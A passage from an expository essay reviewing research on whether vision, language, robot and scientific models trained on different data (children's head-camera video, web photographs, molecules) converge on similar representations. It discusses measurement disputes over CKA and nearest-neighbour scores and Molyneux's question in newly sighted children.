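| A tenth of ImageNet (128,000 photographs) | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Ego4D, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6 |

Child S's 194 hours contain about 3.5 million frames, and training on them worked as well on these tests as training on 128,000 photographs. Repetition must explain some of this, since one frame differs little from the next. But footage from more homes did not help much. Adding the other two children's footage raised the average by half a point, and the Ego4D sample, which should include about 50 people, did slightly worse than child S alone. The Kinetics sample, with nearly 90,000 separate clips, did best of the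 video collections. The standard errors across tasks are 6 to 8 points, so I wouldn't read much into any one of these small gaps.

The tests also favour photographs. One task uses ImageNet, another uses 17 altered versions of it, and several use other web photographs. Only one uses frames from child S's camera. Some of the 30-point gap may therefore come from unfamiliar test images, a problem that also affects brain recordings of people looking at photographs.

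In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added speech. Their model, CVCL, learned to match frames from child S's camera with what adults were saying at the time, much as CLIP matches images with captions. Its training data came from 61 hours of footage and contained 600,285 frames and 37,500 utterances. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues report that CVCL was about as accurate as CLIP on frames from the child's own recordings, but far less accurate on photographs of single objects against a white background. On these photographs, CVCL picked the one out of four that matched a word 36.2% of the time, compared with 98.8% for CLIP and 25% for guessing.

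Ke and colleagues suspected that CVCL's vision network had learned more than this test could detect. They looked for artificial neurons that respond to one kind of object, and used the relevant neuron's response to choose among the four pictures. CVCL's accuracy rose to 77.8%, compared with 91.9% for an ImageNet network and 89.8% for CLIP. A network trained on the same child's video without any speech reached 77.7%, so the speech seems to have added little to what the vision network learned. These figures somewhat overstate CVCL's performance, because the method only tests a network on objects for which it has a matching neuron. CVCL had one for slightly under half of the 200 object classes, and even an untrained network had a nominal match for about 28%.

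BabyView, introduced in *The BabyView dataset* (Long, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), is a larger and sharper collection. A later release has 868 hours of video from 31 children, according to *Characterizing young children's everyday activities using video question-answering models*. Long and colleagues trained vision models on the first release and found that accuracy rose with the amount of footage but stayed below that of models trained on curated images. *EgoBabyVLM* has since used BabyView to train a CLIP-like model and one that generates text about its visual input.

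Part of the gap probably comes from using training methods developed for photographs. DINO treats each frame as a separate picture, so it ignores the link between one view of a cup and the next. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained networks on stretches of video instead. These networks learned more accurate and more robust object representations than networks trained on single frames from the same footage. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, kept the frames in order and imitated how infants' sight develops, starting with blurred grey pictures and moving to sharp, coloured ones. This also worked better than standard training on infants' head-camera video.

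### Direct comparisons of the representations

Two of these studies went beyond accuracy and compared representations directly, although neither used the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

Ke and colleagues used CKA to compare CVCL, layer by layer, with CLIP and with a network trained on ImageNet. The early layers were fairly similar, but CVCL's last layer had very low similarity to every layer of both web models. We would expect this pattern from the controlled experiments, but the training data are only one possible cause. CVCL also had far fewer images than CLIP, and it learned from speech while the ImageNet network learned from labels. The test images were ImageNet photographs, which suit the web models but not CVCL. To interpret the low score, we would also need to know how similar the last layers of the two web models are to each other, since those models also have different training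 objectives.

Orhan and Lake kept the method and network design constant in their comparison. For each network, they averaged the vectors of all test images in each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, giving one point per category. They then used t-SNE, which draws such points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together, and measured how well a linear formula could predict one network's map from another's. On average, the maps of the networks trained on children's video matched the Ego4D map at 93.1%, compared with 91.4% for the map from a hundredth of ImageNet, 90.6% for a tenth of ImageNet and 90.4% for Kinetics.

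All four figures are high, and the head-camera networks resemble each other slightly more than they resemble the rest. The network trained on a tenth of ImageNet was about as accurate as the children's networks, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why the Ego4D map was closer. The test is coarse, though, because averaging over a category removes the differences between individual pictures, and t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two.

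The maps do support coarse agreement. In the network trained on child S's video, dogs, birds, vehicles, clothing and food each tend to form a cluster, even though the training used no labels and the child is unlikely to have seen most of ImageNet's dog breeds. An untrained network shows much weaker clusters or none. An image's nearest neighbours are less reliable. The network's closest matches for a photograph of an elephant included some dogs and primates, and its matches for a thatched roof included rolls of hay, which have a similar texture.

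### Which images serve a robot best

Few robot developers have enough robot data to train a vision network from scratch, so they usually pretrain it on other images and then teach the robot its task from demonstrations. First-person video seems well suited to pretraining because it shows hands using objects from roughly where a robot's camera would be. Whether it works better than curated photographs depends on the training method and on whether the tests use a real robot.

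Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023), in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, took a million images from each of five collections and pretrained a copy of the same network on each set. They used the masked autoencoder (MAE) method, which hides three quarters of an image and trains the network to fill in the rest. They then trained each network further on demonstrations of 13 simulated tasks and three real ones, with at most 50 demonstrations per task. In the real pouring task, a robot arm had to lift an unfamiliar cup and pour almonds from it into an unfamiliar bowl.

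| Pretraining images | Simulated tasks | Real tasks | Pouring only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinetics (YouTube clips of actions) | 69% | 44% | 50% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 72% | 41% | 44% |
| 100 Days of Hands (YouTube clips of hands at work) | 67% | 38% | 19% |
| RoboNet (robot arms moving at random) | 65% | 30% | 13% |
| Ego4D (adults' head cameras) | 74% | 28% | 19% |
| None | 38% | 0% | 0% |

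On the real robot, models trained on the three collections curated from the internet did best, and Dasari and colleagues found the same grouping when they replaced MAE with a contrastive method. This evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each real-robot average has a standard error of about 7 points, which gives the 13-point gap between ImageNet and Ego4D a standard error of about 10. In simulation, Ego4D came out slightly ahead, but simulated success predicted real success only weakly across all the models they tested (R² = 32%).

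Dasari and colleagues attribute this to variety. Frames from one Ego4D video look alike, and nobody balanced the collection, so objects such as cups and blocks rarely appear. Variety also seems to matter more than quantity. A mixture of all five collections scored 41% on the real tasks, and doubling it in the same proportions did not change the score. Adding a million frames of hands at work instead raised it to 60%.

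Of the five datasets, RoboNet is the most like the warehouse robot's own data, since its robot arms pushed things around in bins with no purpose. The network pretrained on it succeeded at stacking blocks 76% of the time, at least as often as the other four, but had the lowest score with unfamiliar cups. RoboNet's images came from only four laboratories.

Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, tested how much additional first-person video would help. They collected over 4,000 hours from seven sources, pretrained networks with MAE and tested them on 17 simulated tasks with their weights frozen. With Ego4D alone, their larger network averaged 63.5%. Adding more video of people handling objects raised this to 64.4%, while adding a similar number of frames from walks through houses raised it to 67.1%. With both additions, the average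 was 67.2%. Adding ImageNet's photographs to these more than four million video frames raised it to 68.7%, and they named the resulting network VC-1.

VC-1 also beat CLIP on all seven groups of tasks, although CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web images. This supports training on first-person video, but CLIP also had a different objective, and training to match images with captions may discard details such as the exact position of a cup's handle. Majumdar and colleagues' main comparisons do not include a network trained with MAE on ImageNet alone. Dasari and colleagues made that comparison on their real robot, where VC-1 reached 33% and their own ImageNet network reached 41%.

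*A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the training method as well as the data. The data were 241,000 images each from ImageNet, photographs of busy scenes, captioned web images and Ego4D. On simulated tasks such as opening a cabinet, DINO and a related method called iBOT did best. Both generally did best when trained on ImageNet's pictures of single objects, and much worse when trained on photographs of busy scenes. Success on the tasks correlated with how well a network's attention picked out whole objects (0.72).

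They then built a method, SlotMIM, that first groups the patches of an image into objects and then compares the objects. This changed the ranking, and pretraining on a million Ego4D frames gave the highest success of any combination at handling objects. Scene photographs were better for finding a named object in a building, at 62.0% against 48.4%, though the network trained on them had three times as many images. ImageNet's advantage with DINO may therefore come largely from its photographers having already isolated the object. All these robot tests were simulated, so Dasari and colleagues' warning applies to them.

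### A weaker representation or a different one

Suppose the network trained on child S's video represents the family's cup as more similar to the high chair's yellow tray than to other cups. The network may have learned an immature version of the web model's representation, which more data would correct. Or it may have correctly learned that the cup and tray occur together in that kitchen, in which case more footage of the same kitchen would strengthen the association.

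Orhan and Lake's results on backgrounds support the first reading. Their networks trained on children's head-camera video gave more weight to the background than a network trained on all of ImageNet did, and were worse at recognizing objects that had moved to a new setting. Networks trained on a tenth or a hundredth of ImageNet had the same weakness, so seeing objects against too few backgrounds seems to be enough to cause it, even in photographs that people composed.

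The SlotMIM results support the second. The method learned to pick out whole objects when trained on photographs, and finer parts when trained on Ego4D. Wen and colleagues suggest that frames from one video share a background, so a network that has to tell them apart concentrates on small differences in the foreground. If the Ego4D network had merely learned less, it should have done worse at everything, but it did best at handling objects and worse at navigation. However, the evidence that it learned finer parts is a set of illustrations, and nobody has measured whether the two networks have different neighbours.

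Ke and colleagues found fewer neurons for objects and scenes in CVCL than in an ImageNet network, and they interpret this as a lack of high-level concepts. But CVCL could also have high-level concepts that they missed, because they matched neurons against a fixed list of concepts that people have named. They would not have counted a neuron that responded to "things within reach of the high chair", for example.

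The effect of composition is hard to isolate because scale and variety change with it. Footage from one home has few objects, backgrounds and independent scenes, and any of these could produce poor neighbours even if people framed pictures the same way. Matching the number of frames doesn't remove the problem, since 3.5 million frames of one household contain far fewer separate scenes than 3.5 million photographs. Comparing networks of equal accuracy is more promising. The networks trained on child S and on a tenth of ImageNet did equally well. If the child's network is only a weaker version of the full ImageNet network, it should share about as many nearest neighbours with that network as the one trained on a tenth of ImageNet does. If it shares clearly fewer, the kind of data made a difference beyond the amount. Orhan and Lake have published these networks, so anyone with a suitable set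 of images could run the comparison.

### Where the camera points

High agreement would not refute the selection view either, because head-camera video is also selected. Infants usually turn their heads towards what they look at, and *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. Orhan and Lake accept that the child has already structured the video to some extent. Parents also choose which hour of the week to record.

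*Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) isolates the effect of gaze on what a network learns. It uses head-camera video and eye-tracking from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers, and crops the same kind of footage in different ways to make several training sets. The crops follow the toddlers' gaze in one set, follow the adults' gaze in another, and jump to random points in a third. The events in front of the camera stay the same, so any difference between the resulting networks comes from where the crops fall. The paper concludes that the toddlers' way of looking helps a network learn objects.

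In the PMI formula, gaze is another selection rate s(a, b). If a toddler looks at a cup mainly while someone fills it, the head camera records the cup with a hand and a jug, and seldom alone on a shelf, which changes the odds ratios. Toddlers and photographers share some interests, including faces, hands and food, and these shared interests could make a model trained on a toddler's video agree with a web model.

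A robot that steers its own camera would also select what it sees, but according to its task. It might look at the rim of a cup, where it has to grip, and never at the face of the person who put the cup down. The ceiling camera in the warehouse doesn't turn towards anything. RoboNet comes closest to this lack of selection among the collections researchers have used for pretraining, because its arms moved at random, though people still chose what to put in the bins.

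## Comparisons of finished models and the dispute over the measure

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from models that others had already trained. Researchers download dozens of them, give each the same inputs and compare the kernels. This takes much less compute than training networks from scratch, so the comparisons can include very large models and many training methods. But the researchers can't control the training data, which for most of these models came from the web.

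### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues gave 78 vision models 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of labelled scenes, and tested each model on 19 other classification tasks. A model counted as solving a task if it scored at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They grouped the models by competence and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour scores (k = 10) within each group. The most competent models agreed closely with each other, while the weak ones varied much more.

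Another possible explanation is the models' training data. Seventeen of the 78 models were vision transformers of various sizes, trained with methods such as CLIP and DINO, and one was an untrained network. The other 60 were smaller networks that learned without labels. Four of these were trained on ImageNet or Places photographs, and 56 on collections that Baradad and colleagues had used in research on training with artificial images. Nine of those collections were synthetic, and the other 47 were a mixture of realistic and synthetic ones.

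A network trained only on computer-generated patterns will probably solve few of the 19 tasks, so grouping the models by competence also roughly groups them by training data. The strong group would consist mostly of models trained on photographs, and the weak group of models trained on dozens of different artificial datasets. Supporters of the selection view would expect the same result.

The same 78 models could provide a better test, because some networks trained on synthetic images may solve as many tasks as a network trained on photographs. If such pairs also had the same neighbours, this would be strong evidence for the structure view, because no photographer chose what the synthetic images show. Huh and colleagues sorted the models by competence and not by training data, so their result doesn't settle the question.

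Huh and colleagues also cite an older test called model stitching. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trainable layer. If the combined network still classifies images well, the second network can use what the first one has computed. They found that this worked for a network trained on ImageNet's objects and one trained on Places scenes, and that early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Huh and colleagues take the result as a sign that representations are partly independent of the training data.

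Stitching is a lenient test, though, because the joining layer lets two networks pass even if their nearest neighbours differ, as the linear formulas for predicting brain activity do. The two collections also have similar origins, since the makers of both found their photographs by searching the web.

### Images, captions and a score of 0.16

The paper's best-known result comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia and gave the photographs to the vision models and the captions to the language models. For each pair of models, they computed the neighbour score for every combination of layers and kept the highest. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also agreed more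 with the language models.

CLIP, which had learned from images and text together, agreed most with the language models. When developers trained it further to classify ImageNet pictures, its agreement with the language models fell. Further training on a narrow task can therefore move a model away from the others.

The highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an image's ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or reflects major differences still to explain.

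Some of the gap comes from what captions leave out. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of photographs to several lengths. The longer the description, the better the language models' neighbours matched the vision models'. This fits their suggestion that lost information limits agreement. But the experiment changed only the test items, not the models or their training data. It therefore helps to answer Efros's objection about what words can convey, but has little bearing on whether photographers' habits shape what models learn.

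### What finished models reveal about training data

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. Some collections contained everyday photographs of many kinds, some only flowers or aircraft, and some medical images. They computed CKA between every two models on each collection, then checked whether the pairs that agreed most on one collection also agreed most on another. The pairs generally did, with an average correlation of 0.756 between collections. The main exceptions were the aircraft and medical images, so comparing models on everyday photographs was a poor guide to how they would compare on a tissue sample.

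The training objective mattered most. Models trained on images with text agreed most with each other, and models trained without labels or text had the most stable relationships across collections. Training data seemed to matter little, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the objective in finished models. Among the 64 models, only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets, all the models trained on ImageNet-21k (a larger version of ImageNet) used labels, and no image–text model was trained on ImageNet. The image–text models might agree because they all learned to match pictures with captions, or because the pictures and captions all came from similar web pages.

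Ciernik and colleagues also left out models trained on specialized or synthetic images, whose data would differ most. They limit their conclusion to models trained on large and diverse collections, and report that less diverse training data did have a noticeable effect.

Ciernik and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that strong models have similar representations. On collections with a single subject, such as flowers, two models that both did well almost always had similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs did well despite having quite different representations. The researchers suggest that varied photographs contain more clues, such as the background, so models can succeed in more ways. They conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the images used to test it.

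*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a larger comparison by Florian Mahner and colleagues, examined which parts of a model's kernel recur in other models. It took 156 of its 162 models from the earlier survey of 224 by Conwell and colleagues (2024), in which training images had mattered most for the match with the brain. The larger comparison seems at first to rule out training data as an explanation, but it asked a different question from the survey.

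They gave every model 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object and broke each model's table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension lists how strongly each picture belongs to some group, such as food or red things. They paired each dimension with its counterpart in every other model and averaged how well they matched to get a universality score, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54. For comparison, repeated analyses of a single model matched each other at a median of 0.84.

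People looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension. They judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped pictures by kind of object or idea, sometimes along with appearance, and they found no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. But the dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to that model's kernel as the universal ones did. A web model could therefore share "food" and "animals" with every other model while much of its geometry came from features that no other model has.

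Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither the size nor the choice of training data substantially changed universality. They compared six models trained on standard ImageNet with six trained on ImageNet-21k and found no difference. They also compared seven versions of CLIP with the same architecture and objective but different training data. The universality scores of these seven varied less than those of seven models drawn at random from the 162.

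Both comparisons cover a narrow range of training data. The two ImageNets come from the same project, and all seven versions of CLIP learned from captioned web images. Randomly drawn models also differ in architecture and objective, so we would expect them to vary more even if training data had a considerable effect.

The evidence from other kinds of data suggests the opposite. Of the training collections that Mahner and colleagues name, only Taskonomy does not consist of web photographs. It contains images from three-dimensional scans of building interiors, and 25 of the models learned from it, each with a different task. These 25 had low universality, with group averages from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models.

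Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrowness of the tasks. The tasks clearly matter, because all 25 networks had the same images and architecture but differed in universality. However, the highest group average belonged to semantic tasks such as classifying objects and scenes, which many of the ImageNet models had also learned to do. The unusual images are therefore a plausible part of the explanation. Separating the effect of the tasks from that of the images would require training networks on the same 25 tasks with web photographs.

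Mahner and colleagues also analysed four networks outside the main set that differed only in their training images. The one trained on faces had a universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects had 0.102 to 0.106. Training on faces instead of varied objects therefore roughly halved the score, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that data make no substantial difference. It would be safer to conclude that replacing one broad collection of web photographs with another makes little difference.

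The definition of universality adds to the problem, because a dimension is universal if most of the 162 models have it, and most of them learned from web photographs. A model that had learned something true about the world from other data would get a low score if most of the models had not learned it.

One result does favour the structure view. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex (r = 0.74), and macaques do not learn to see from the web. The monkeys viewed photographs of objects that people had chosen, so the test covers only part of what they can see. Still, shared web data alone can't explain why a monkey's brain resembles the shared part of these models more than the rest.

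### Molecules instead of photographs

Models of molecules and materials learn from data that no photographer selected. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares nearly sixty models that predict the behaviour of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of letters, others as a graph of atoms and bonds or as the positions of its atoms in space. These inputs record the same physical object in different ways, as a photograph and a force reading can record the same cup.

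The strong models agreed closely on structures like those in their training data, including models with different kinds of input, while the weak models differed from one another. This supports the structure view better than most comparisons of web models do, because a molecule's behaviour doesn't depend on what people find interesting.

People still select the data. Chemists choose which compounds to make or simulate, and many training sets contain energies and forces calculated with similar approximations. If two models learn from calculations with the same error, their predictions can share that error.

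On structures very unlike the training data, most models produced representations that contained little information. These representations also agreed, but only because the models no longer distinguished the structures. Similarly, if someone tested a web model and the warehouse robot on objects that neither had encountered in training, their kernels might look alike because each model gave all the objects nearly the same representation. A high score is therefore evidence of shared structure only if each model also distinguishes the inputs well.

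### How the size of a model inflates scores

The scores are also in dispute. Gröger and colleagues show that many similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated.

The first cause is width, the number of numbers in each vector. Suppose two models assign d random numbers to each of n inputs, independently of each other. The two lists have no real relationship, but CKA adds up squared agreements between every number in one list and every number in the other, and squares can't cancel. For independent numbers of equal variance, the expected CKA works out at about

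$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two meaningless representations of 1,024 inputs would get a CKA of about 0.5 if their vectors had 1,024 numbers each, and about 0.8 if they had 4,096. Real models use their numbers less evenly, which usually makes the effect smaller, but longer vectors still raise the score. The mutual nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on the length of the vectors.

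The second cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144, so deeper models look more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both causes by shuffling. They keep the photographs in order, randomly reassign the captions and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score s so that τ becomes zero and a perfect score remains 1:

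$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.30 with a vision model, and a large one has a CKA of 0.45 with the same vision model. If the thresholds from shuffled data are 0.25 and 0.41, the calibrated scores are 0.05/0.75 and 0.04/0.59. Both are about 0.07, so calibration removes the apparent convergence.

Gröger and colleagues found something close to this when they repeated the comparison of images and captions with 204 pairs of models. The table shows how strongly each measure of agreement correlated with the language models' ability.

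| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of vectors can be rotated onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The neighbour score kept its trend, while the two global measures lost about half of theirs. Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that weights only nearby items, and it showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations became more similar in which items are close together, but not in how close they are. Comparing video with text gave the same pattern if the video model was large enough.

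Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a weaker form of the original hypothesis, not a refutation.

Shuffling removes only agreement that would arise between unrelated representations. If an image model and a language model both place cups near saucers because people photograph and describe them together, that agreement disappears when the captions are shuffled, so the calibration correctly counts it as genuine but does not show where it came from.

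### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues accept that the neighbour score is well above chance on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, but doubt that it measures close agreement. They kept the 1,024 pictures and captions as queries and searched for each model's neighbours in larger and larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in one of 15 million, and the score at k = 1 fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

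The chance level also falls, to less than one in a million, so 0.008 is still far above what unrelated models would produce. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not the issue, because two models with the same representation would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size.

A score might fall in a larger collection because the task is harder. Comparisons between models of the same modality test this explanation. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA shared their single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time at every collection size up to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35–45% of the time. Agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP, which have different developers and training methods, also remained fairly stable. Over the same range, agreement between images and text at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold.

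The researchers also tested other explanations for the fall in scores. Scores still fell as the collection grew when they chose the best layers again for each collection, and when they used other vision and language models. New captions of about 500 words, written by one of Google's Gemini models, raised the scores at every size but did not stop the fall. Few matches remained in the largest collections, and many of those were near-duplicates, such as two crops of one picture, that the researchers had failed to remove.

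The score did not fall when k grew with the collection. If k is 1% of the collection, the models' lists of nearest neighbours overlap about as much among millions of items as among a thousand. So image and language models reliably agree on which broad region an item belongs to. Koepke and colleagues argue that convergence on a single representation would also require agreement on the close neighbours.

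The size of the collection also affects the trend that made the hypothesis famous. With a million Wikipedia pictures and a measure based on each picture's 10 nearest neighbours, better language models no longer agreed more with the vision model DINOv2. The trend returned when Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% instead.

Koepke and colleagues then tested more recent language models on the original 1,024 pairs. They used the older models in their full set of 55 to predict how well the stronger, newer ones should agree with DINOv2. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the prediction was worse than using the newer models' average, because agreement had levelled off. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued. DINOv2 was the vision model throughout, and keeping the vision model fixed can itself limit how far agreement rises. The levelling-off appeared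 with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they leave improving the language and vision models together to future work.

### What counts as local

Both groups find that image and language models share neighbours among 1,024 pairs, which Gröger and colleagues call local agreement and Koepke and colleagues call coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%. In a collection of 15 million, that share would be 150,000 pictures, which few people would call a local neighbourhood. On this reading, the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that largely vanishes both reflect the same coarse overlap.

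The disagreement is partly about what "local" means. Gröger and colleagues contrast local with global, and call a measure local if it ignores how distant items relate to each other. Koepke and colleagues focus on how similar the neighbours really are, so a list of ten neighbours that Gröger and colleagues would call local can still be too coarse by their standard.

Koepke and colleagues' criticism doesn't fully account for the difference between the measures. Even if CKA and the neighbour score captured the same coarse overlap, that wouldn't explain why calibration weakens the trend in CKA but not in the neighbour score. Part of the answer may be that Gröger and colleagues concentrate on whether agreement grows as models improve, while Koepke and colleagues also look at how high it is. Using richer captions for the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, Koepke and colleagues found calibrated CKA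 scores of up to 0.82 between images and text, which is high global agreement even if it doesn't increase with better models.

Koepke and colleagues explain the high CKA by examining ImageNet pictures with long captions. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the vectors vary most. When the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of an image model and a language model, the rank correlation between the two models' tables of distances was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they added the weaker directions. Adding these directions also kept bringing each model closer to its own full ordering of the pictures, so they were not noise, and the two models arranged the pictures differently in detail.

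One of their results fits the conclusion less well. Across all ImageNet pictures, the rank correlation between images and text was 51–58% of the correlation between two vision models. Within single categories, such as when comparing one cup with another, it was 77–85%. If models agree on categories and differ mainly in the details, we would expect the percentage to be lower within categories. Two vision models may also agree less on these details, which would raise the percentage. But the figures at least suggest that image and language models share some structure finer than the category, which is closer to Gröger and colleagues' position.

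Huh and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism in 2024. They wrote that the limit set by lossy observations "might or might not be practically important". They also reported that the trend became clearer as they considered fewer neighbours, although they tested this only within the small collection. Isola discussed the disagreement with Koepke and colleagues. They now say the limit is important, because longer captions stopped helping at about 100 to 250 words, when images and text still agreed much less than two vision models did.

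For the warehouse robot, the choice of measure depends on the question. Comparing the nearest 1% of neighbours would show whether the robot and a web model both separate crockery from packaging. Checking whether both place a cup next to a saucer rather than a tin would require a large collection and very few neighbours.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Two networks can also have similar representations because they process the same inputs with similar machinery. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured this in 14 language models of different families. They gave the models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions with random settings. The untrained networks' representations were more similar, with an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training, and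 a neighbour score of 0.592, compared with 0.435.

The CKA figures may be inflated, because Usama and Chang used the uncalibrated version and language models' vectors often contain several thousand numbers. With 800 inputs, unrelated random vectors of 3,000 numbers would score about 0.79. The neighbour scores are harder to dismiss, because with k = 5 and 800 questions the chance level is below 0.01. The untrained networks probably score above chance because they all received the same text. Almost any network of this type will tend to produce similar vectors for two questions that share many words or the same layout.

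Usama and Chang conclude that language models start out similar and become less so with training, the opposite of what the hypothesis implies. The scores alone can't establish this, since training may replace one kind of similarity with another. Two untrained networks may both represent two questions as similar because they have the same layout, while two trained networks may do so because both questions are about gravity. The similarity based on subject could be new even though the overall score is lower. In vision, at least, the similarity between networks is mostly learned, since Mahner and colleagues' untrained networks scored close to the minimum on universality.

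This problem also affects comparisons of images with captions less. A photograph and its caption have no pixels or words in common, so there is little reason to expect an untrained vision model and an untrained language model to agree. Agreement between trained vision and language models is therefore valuable evidence that they have learned something in common, even when the score is low.

Usama and Chang also found that the models agreed more on questions that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The neighbour scores differed in the same direction, though the pattern was reversed in mathematics. If agreement came mainly from representing reality correctly, we would expect it to be highest where the models are right. These groups contain only 201 and 224 questions, so width inflates their CKA scores even more than the others. Still, this result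 and the collapse of the scientific models on unfamiliar structures both illustrate that models can share mistakes.

### Agreement between models with the same source

We can infer more about the robot from low scores between web models than from high ones. An image model and a language model trained on web data share the physical world and many of the choices people made in recording it. If they still disagree about close neighbours, we have less reason to expect agreement from a gripper model, which shares only the world with them. The results of Koepke and colleagues are therefore evidence against close agreement from a robot with other senses. They are weaker evidence about a robot with a camera, because two vision models agree much better than an image model and a language model do.

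High scores between web models don't show why the models agree. Suppose researchers solved every measurement problem and found that the best image and language models shared nine out of ten neighbours in a collection of a billion items. If the models' training data came from a single source, that result would fit the structure view and the selection view equally well. Testing more web models wouldn't help, even if their architectures and objectives differed, because they would still share that source.

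## People who lack a sense

People born blind allow a different kind of comparison, because they live among nearly the same events as sighted people but perceive them without sight. They grow up around the same cups and bowls, often in the same households, but learn about them through their other senses and from what people say.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688, the Irish natural philosopher William Molyneux wrote to John Locke about a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? According to *Many Molyneux Questions*, Locke seems to have taken this as a question about whether sight and touch share one idea of a sphere or each have their own. Locke believed they each have their own, so he expected the man to fail.

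In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues published a test of five people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had just had surgery for blindness present from birth. Before surgery, they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes. Within 48 hours of the operation, each examined a simple toy shape and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and then looked at the pair, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

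Three of the five retook the test with new shapes and no training in between, one after five days, one after a week and one after almost five months. All three improved significantly, to about 80% according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See, Do They Know What They’re Looking*.

I don't think the initial failure is evidence against the structure view. A kernel records which objects are alike within one sense, but not which seen object corresponds to which felt one. With only a cube and a sphere, the kernel contains a single similarity between different objects, which is the same however the man pairs them. He could therefore fail even if his two senses had identical kernels. With many objects, he could in principle find the pairing from the pattern of similarities, but someone who has been able to see for two days has little visual experience to use.

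If the two kernels already match, a few objects that a person both sees and holds should be enough to pair up the rest. The children's quick improvement on new shapes fits this. Held and colleagues preferred a more modest explanation, that the children had learned to use corners, edges and curves, which both senses register. They also left open whether the children would have succeeded at once if they could have seen in three dimensions. The 92% score doesn't answer that question, because a person can match two views of a block without grasping its solid shape.

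Later cases also show fast learning. *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a Tibetan girl who reached accurately for objects 24 minutes after first seeing. On the second day, she recognized by sight an object that she had held and looked at together. On the third day, she recognized by sight an object that she had only held. That was also the first day she could match objects by touch alone or by sight alone, so the link between the senses developed about as early as her memory for objects within each sense.

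In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (2023), Maimon, Netzer and colleagues tested two boys in Ethiopia four and five days after surgery. Each boy matched a felt shape to a seen one in 9 of 10 trials, which someone guessing would do about 1% of the time. But a third boy, who had always been able to see with one eye, got only 6 of 10 right, so the test may be noisy. The first two boys could already detect a moving hand before their operations.

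In *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021) found that some people who gain sight late eventually combine vision and touch as well as possible, but that this takes years and depends on how sharp their sight becomes.

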